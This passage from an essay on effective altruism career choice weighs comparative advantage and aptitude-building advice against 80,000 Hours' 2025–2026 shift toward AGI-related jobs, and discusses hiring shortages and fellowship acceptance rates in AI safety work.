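Todd thought that effective altruism met all three conditions, at least to some extent, but he called the article a set of research notes and said he was pretty uncertain about many of its findings. He noted that in a large population, one more person barely changes the value of the next, so comparative advantage may matter less there than in a small team. He therefore advised people to start from their single-player advantage and adjust it only as far as they had evidence about everyone else. His own career was an easy case. He and a colleague,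 Matt, were considering whether to run 80,000 Hours or earn money to fund it. Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive.

### What the models mean for Wong

Wong said she expected only a small minority to have a comparative advantage in AI. If she meant that few people are very good at it, Dave is a counterexample. Someone mediocre at AI safety may still have a comparative advantage there if the field has room and the people who would do it better have even better options elsewhere. To support her estimate, Wong would need a count of the open places and some idea of what everyone else could do instead.

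Todd's article does support Wong's wish for people who know different industries. He writes that the movement should have "a couple of people within each major area of expertise" to advise the others and connect them with other communities. But he adds that those few provide a large part of the value. Even if Wong split her industries into fifty separate fields, two people in each would total only a hundred. Anyone beyond that would need another reason to go, such as starting a company in a poor country.

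The kind of expertise matters too. Todd advised people to learn skills that are rare in the general population, such as knowledge of biological risks, because he expected the movement to become more like that population as it grew. Expertise in manufacturing and logistics is rare in effective altruism but common outside it, and the movement can recruit or consult people who have spent decades in those fields. Greg Lewis, a doctor, is a better model for Wong's readers. He concluded that practising medicine wasn't how he could do the most good. Few researchers in the movement had medical training, which suggested that he had a comparative advantage in research on biological risks. His unusual background was valuable because he could apply it to a problem the movement considered pressing.

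Wong's case is weakest where it relies on people responding to each other's career choices. Todd warned that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore each other's choices, and effective altruists disagree about causes. An AI researcher won't switch to agriculture just because a new graduate has left agriculture for AI. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* proposes that people with different priorities swap causes. Allison cares most about animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, while Bettina, an economist and former farm-animal activist, now thinks AI matters far more. Each would do better work on the other's preferred cause, so they could make more progress on both by swapping. The post concedes that hardly anyone does this and that explicit swaps would usually be impractical. One reader added that an advantage can vanish when somebody better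 arrives, leaving a good researcher stuck in an operations job that was urgent five years earlier.

Neither model implies that people should do whatever they are best at. In April 2022 Ben West described applicants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and events, who thought they should stay in their jobs because they were the world's best at optimising their company's obscure database. He replied that the world sometimes needs a middling graphic designer at the right organisation more than a superb database optimiser somewhere else. He advised people to apply and let the employer compare the candidates. A software engineer commented that he had had little luck with engineering jobs in the movement but kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. He wondered whether his advantage was in writing, though he still thought he was better at engineering.

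### Karnofsky's aptitudes

Kwa cited Holden Karnofsky to argue against searching for undiscovered causes, but Karnofsky's career advice was much closer to Wong's. In *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*, Karnofsky (2021) suggested choosing an aptitude to build, such as running organisations, communication, research or software engineering, before worrying about a particular job or cause. A person can usually tell within a few years whether she is becoming good at something, whereas getting a job in a chosen cause depends heavily on luck. For someone learning to run organisations, he thought performing well early on mattered more than having an employer with an exciting mission.

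Karnofsky's main reason was that differences in success within an aptitude are probably much larger than the differences between aptitudes. He expected a person barely able to keep a job to have less impact than a high performer elsewhere, even if the job is high-impact in theory. He advised readers to do what they would succeed at and to take their feelings about the work seriously. This advice is also the best answer to Wong's worry in the comments about burnout, since Karnofsky thought people are more likely to succeed at work they enjoy.

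Karnofsky also said that people whose skills never lead to a job on the movement's top problems can donate, spread ideas among people they know and set an example. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, he pointed out that people who excel get to know others who excel, and can persuade them to do a lot of good.

But Karnofsky was writing for people who had already decided that the long-term future matters most, and he chose his aptitudes with that in mind. His claim that success matters more than the choice of aptitude doesn't show that it matters more than the choice between poverty and AI, which is the choice Kwa's large numbers are about. He also valued transferable skills. Someone who learns to manage projects at a food company can later use that skill at an AI safety organisation, but much of what she knows about food won't be useful there. And he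 wanted people to be ready to change jobs if a big opportunity came up, even late in a career and for less pay and status. Wong's post has no such condition, and a graduate who follows it and goes into manufacturing could stay there for forty years without asking again whether she should leave.

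## Is there now a place in AI work for most people?

The strongest current case against Wong is that transformative AI may arrive soon, and that AI work now needs so many ordinary skills that people don't have to be researchers to do it. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board thinks transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will quite likely arrive by 2040. If so, a graduate who goes into manufacturing in 2026 has about fourteen years to influence how the change goes, and most of her career will come after it, since she can expect to work until the late 2060s.

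### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours had long put AI first while still advising people on many other problems. In an announcement on the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people could still shape the laws and norms for the technology, and that few were trying. It wanted to cover AI safety well before anything else, and admitted that it had too few researchers and writers to do so.

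The staff shortage is a good reason for an organisation to specialise, but it has no bearing on what a particular student should do. 80,000 Hours distinguished between these questions. It thought that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI, but not that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. These views are compatible because most people can't get one of the very best jobs in any field.

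Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours also referred to AGI by 2030 in the version on its own website. It then changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above half. A few years make a big difference to a student. Someone who graduates at 22 in 2026 will be 26 in 2030 and 31 in 2035, and can learn a great deal in between.

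One reader liked 80,000 Hours' new direction but was sad to lose an adviser that covered many causes and had spent thirteen years earning people's trust. The reader argued that even if AGI were five years away, the world would need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work, whether or not they believed the forecasts. A staff member agreed about the specialists and said 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website for AI. But the staff wanted to be honest about how urgent they thought the problem was, and the existing site didn't convey that.

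In July 2026, 80,000 Hours went further and stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change on its job board. It kept listing junior jobs in those fields, and its policy didn't change for biosecurity, nuclear security, effective altruism itself or research into humanity's overall priorities. The job board's manager wrote that the year's new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos, had improved faster than expected. The manager thought there were perhaps five years left, and that a good outcome seemed relatively unlikely without a lot more work and a plateau in AI's abilities very unlikely. The manager called this "an all-hands-on-deck situation" and argued that even for human health and animal welfare, the most important thing was now to make the AI transition go well.

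80,000 Hours didn't expect to lose many users. Since the 2025 announcement, about 88 percent of its job board's users had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to transformative AI, 4 percent on a balance of jobs, and 8 percent only or mostly on other jobs. But these users had kept using the board after 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AI and raised its bar for other jobs, so their clicks are poor evidence of what effective altruists in general want to do, and no evidence of what they would be good at.

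The manager also accepted that, on some reasonable views, other jobs could do just as much good. The post included the caveat "We could be wrong," and 80,000 Hours made links to three other job boards more prominent.

### Does fit depend on the cause?

The manager answered two objections that matter for Wong. One was that work in other causes remains much more tractable. The manager considered this fair but thought the urgency and importance of AI outweighed it, and gave no figures.

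The other objection was that some people fit other work better. 80,000 Hours replied that fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every cause needs operations, strategy and communications. By Todd's formula, an accountant who would be equally good at a malaria charity and an AI safety institute should choose the institute even if its job is only slightly more valuable. This is a serious problem for Wong, because it means that being good at something is often no reason to do it outside AI.

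Todd has since described where such people could go. On 7 May 2026 he told the podcast host Qureshi (2026) that organisations often named operations, including management, accounting, hiring and finding offices, as one of their biggest shortages. He called communications another huge bottleneck and saw a huge need in policy and government. He also saw places for lawyers, historians, economists and engineers. He thought people without a background in AI could get into such roles in "just a couple of months" by reading, taking a course, asking people at the organisations what they needed, and producing a piece of work to show employers.

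Todd's list looks a lot like one Wong made in 2022. Replying to Kwa, she wrote that even if AI was the most important problem, the movement would need people who understood communications, policy and grassroots organising. It would also need people from unrelated fields, such as manufacturing, agriculture and shipping, who could understand how AI would affect their industries. She added that there weren't yet openings to do that work directly in AI. She was right that communications and policy skills would be needed, but this weakens her conclusion, because a student with those skills can now apply them to AI. Experts in the other industries still lack such openings. Todd mentions engineers and company-builders who could protect people from pandemics, and suggests that people in global health think about how to use AI, but he doesn't report a shortage of people who know about agriculture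 or shipping.

The argument about fit is weaker for those experts, because much of what they know is useful only in their industry. The longer a plant manager stays, the more of her value comes from knowing which suppliers are reliable or why a production line keeps stopping. Wong wanted people to gain this kind of deep knowledge.

Even some operations jobs are hard to get without knowing about AI safety. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring, separates "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as managing programmes. Organisations can usually fill the hard jobs from outside the field, as 80,000 Hours' argument predicts, but for the soft ones they usually want people who already know AI safety. Government jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Somebody who doubts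 that AI is dangerous will also struggle to persuade an employer who wants committed staff.

People disagree about how long it takes to learn enough about AI safety to work in it. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could do so in weeks for most generalist roles (those outside research and policy), whereas professional judgment and outside relationships take years or decades to build. Zurek thought even junior field-builders, who recruit and train people for AI safety, needed knowledge they couldn't get from another field or a reading group. Commenters found it hard to believe that nobody outside the field could do the job, and one pointed to the Sierra Club, an environmental group that has organised people for 130 years. If the participants are right, a few years in another industry may be good preparation for AI work, because the student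 would start building the judgment and relationships that take longest to develop.

80,000 Hours also conceded that its job board leaves out some people's best opportunities, because it has always listed only jobs that meet a minimum standard of impact. A student therefore can't conclude from a job's absence from the board that it is wrong for her.

### How hard it is to get in

Most people who want to do research in AI safety start with a fellowship, a few months of paid work under a mentor. Zurek found that many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a fellowship, reported a rate of about 3.5 percent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. A commenter on that post guessed that rates had stayed largely constant for two years because programmes had grown along with interest. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. At MATS, one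 of the best-known programmes, the rate fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, when about 7 percent of applicants who completed every stage were accepted.

Applying can still be worthwhile when acceptance rates are low. A student with an independent 3.5 percent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 30 percent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.965¹⁰). This is only an illustration, because an average rate isn't any one applicant's chance, and the chances aren't independent, since a weakness that leads to rejection by one programme will probably lead to rejection by the next.

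There are fewer ways to start outside research. In August 2025 Chris Clay argued that nearly all entry programmes trained researchers, even though people broadly agreed that research wasn't the most neglected career in AI safety. He had finished a selective fellowship for pre-university students and expected to move easily to the next stage, but spent six months applying for fellowships without success. By spring 2026, according to the organisers of the Generator Residency, a new three-month programme for generalists, about 20 research fellowships were expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, while about seven programmes for everyone else would train around 300. The residency had room for 15 to 30. MATS (2026) also added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

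Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, tried to get into AI safety without such a programme. By June 2026, after six months, she had taken a course, attended a conference and nearly finished two unpaid projects for AI safety organisations. She had some promising leads but no contract. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais 2026), she worried that few people would persist as long as she had. A commenter with more than 20 years in communications had also heard that the field needed her skills, but had seen no sign of a shortage. Another thought people should stop saying that AI safety was "bottlenecked on generalists", since workers in real demand don't have to work for free for months.

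These stories come from people with a reason to complain, and those who found a job quickly were less likely to join the discussion. But interviews with experienced professionals and employers in 2026 turned up similar cases. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects position. People with families and no savings find it hardest to keep going.

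### A shortage of people or of jobs?

Employers can complain that they can't find staff while applicants complain that they can't find work. Suppose 300 people apply for a job. If none of them could do it well, skilled people are scarce, and one more ordinary applicant won't help. If 40 of them could do it well, openings are scarce, and the next good applicant mostly competes with others who could also do it well.

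Both shortages exist in AI safety, but they affect different people. The Generator Residency's organisers report that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs attract hundreds of applicants of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. Zurek's review suggests that the people in short supply are mostly experienced:

| Work | Who is scarce | What holds newcomers back |
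|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers, research managers, security experts | Too few mentors |
| Policy | Experienced political operators, people with both technical and policy skills | Location, citizenship, required degrees |
| Operations and field-building | Senior managers who know AI safety | Few training programmes |
| Grantmaking | Grantmakers generally (30 to 60 worldwide) | Jobs that demand an unusual mix of skills |

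Zurek had been around the field for only four months, much of her evidence was old or anecdotal, and a large part of it came from a few organisations. But the pattern makes sense, because organisations can't take on many juniors without senior researchers to supervise them, and they can't grow without a good head of operations. An experienced manager might therefore create several jobs for other people, whereas another junior applicant adds to the competition for existing ones. Zurek also expected the need for junior researchers to keep falling as AI improved.

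Employers may be causing part of the shortage. One organisation asked a recruiter to screen candidates for "taste" and "judgment" without a shared definition of either, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance. But candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in another organisation's work trials, so not every rejection is a mistake. Ben West, who is now trying to hire generalists, said he wanted highly skilled people but couldn't find a way to say so in an advertisement without simply testing applicants' self-confidence.

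80,000 Hours' own figures also suggest that demand is real but modest. Its *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 organisations that found about 181 new placements from the job board, and more low-quality applicants than in 2024. De Santis, in a 2026 recruitment notice for 80,000 Hours, reported that its headhunters had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter and had helped place more than 40 people since 2025, from a database of over 16,000. Many of those 16,000 may not have been looking for a job, but a field hiring on this scale can't yet employ everyone its advisers encourage to apply.

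More money could change that. Zurek expected a stock-market listing by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to bring in more money than the field was ready to manage. But organisations can turn donations into jobs only as fast as they find grantmakers and managers, so experienced people may benefit well before new graduates do.

Todd told Qureshi that people can also help without changing careers, by donating, correcting misconceptions about AI, and building political support for slowing its development if necessary. If these activities count as AI work, nearly everybody has a place in it, but a factory engineer can do all of them while keeping their job. Such a broad definition makes the claim that most people can contribute much easier to defend, but also a much weaker objection to Wong.

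### The case for other causes

80,000 Hours cites Marcus Davis as someone whose arguments might justify a different view. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization based on philosophical arguments* (Davis, 2025) argues that nobody should be confident that any one cause is best. To rank malaria, factory farming and human extinction, people must decide how much animals and future people matter, and how to act when the chance of success is tiny. Philosophers have long argued about these questions, and every answer has implications that many people find hard to accept.

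Davis adds that someone who divides her confidence among several moral theories also needs a rule for turning them into a decision. She could multiply her confidence in each theory by how highly it rates an option and add up the results, or treat the theories as parties bargaining over a budget. Davis tried different rules in a tool made by Rethink Priorities. With the same moral and factual beliefs, some rules gave at least 75 percent of the money to global health, others to animals, and others to preventing global catastrophes. Under some rules, adding a single project to the list could shift most of the money, and slight risk aversion tended to favour global health and animals.

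This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AI is certainly thousands of times more important than poverty. It also makes it harder to justify letting a rough estimate of the relative importance of two causes override a large, well-tested difference in fit. It is less effective against the claim that AI could kill people now alive within ten or fifteen years, because that would be a disaster on nearly any moral view. It also doesn't favour Wong's industries, since the same doubts apply to them. Davis leans towards spreading resources across approaches but doesn't claim to have fully made the case.

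The careers organisation Probably Good reaches a similar position in practice. In a discussion below *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (Hasselblad, 2026), it said it kept its own job board broad because many people should consider jobs outside the usual list once they account for fit, how many more people a field can absorb, and what would happen without them. It has more confidence in the impact of only about 20 percent of its listings. 80,000 Hours' Conor Barnes largely agreed about who should use which board. He recommended his own to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and said the others had more variety for people who were unsure. How many more people a field can absorb is especially relevant here, because another graduate may be less useful on an important problem with hundreds of applicants per job than on a smaller problem with few.

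William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, wants people to take AI seriously without all doing the same work. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), he proposed that the movement keep working on global health, farm animals, AI safety and pandemics, but also take on neglected problems such as the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, the effects of AI on persuasion and democracy, and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15 percent of members work mainly on such problems for now, and 30 percent or more later. He thought an additional person would generally do more good working on them than in technical safety, where some employers were offering new researchers about $1 million a year, including shares.

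But MacAskill admitted that these areas had few organisations or fellowships to join. He expected most people to pursue other careers for a while and switch when the areas were ready. A commenter worried about moving people on too quickly, since those with skills and contacts in a field would lose much of what they had worked for. MacAskill replied that the best opportunities do far more good than the rest, so a movement that gets its priorities wrong does much less good than it could. He also said it would be a mistake for everyone to adopt an AI-centred view of the world.

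### What this means for students

MacAskill pointed out that a typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs around three years to start contributing to AI safety. In the shortest timelines she would arrive too late to do much, so she should care more about the longer ones. Todd similarly told Qureshi that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date. A senior official can influence AI policy now, while a new graduate may do better to spend some years becoming more useful.

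The 2026 job board policy reflects this difference. A mid-career nurse or vet who wants to stay in global health or animal welfare will no longer find suitable jobs in those fields on the board, but a new graduate still will. 80,000 Hours planned to expand its criteria for early-career jobs slightly. It thinks junior staff at some charities in these fields learn to estimate probabilities carefully and compare expected results, which is good training for work on AI.

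So a student who wants to start in global health can do much of what Wong recommended, including becoming good at a job outside AI, and still follow 80,000 Hours' advice. But 80,000 Hours hopes she will later take her skills to AI, whereas Wong wanted people to stay long enough to understand an industry and solve its problems. The policy also covers jobs that 80,000 Hours judges to be good training, and a job in a food factory may not qualify. The two plans could look identical for the first few years, until she is offered a senior job outside AI, which Wong would want her to consider but 80,000 Hours would no longer list.
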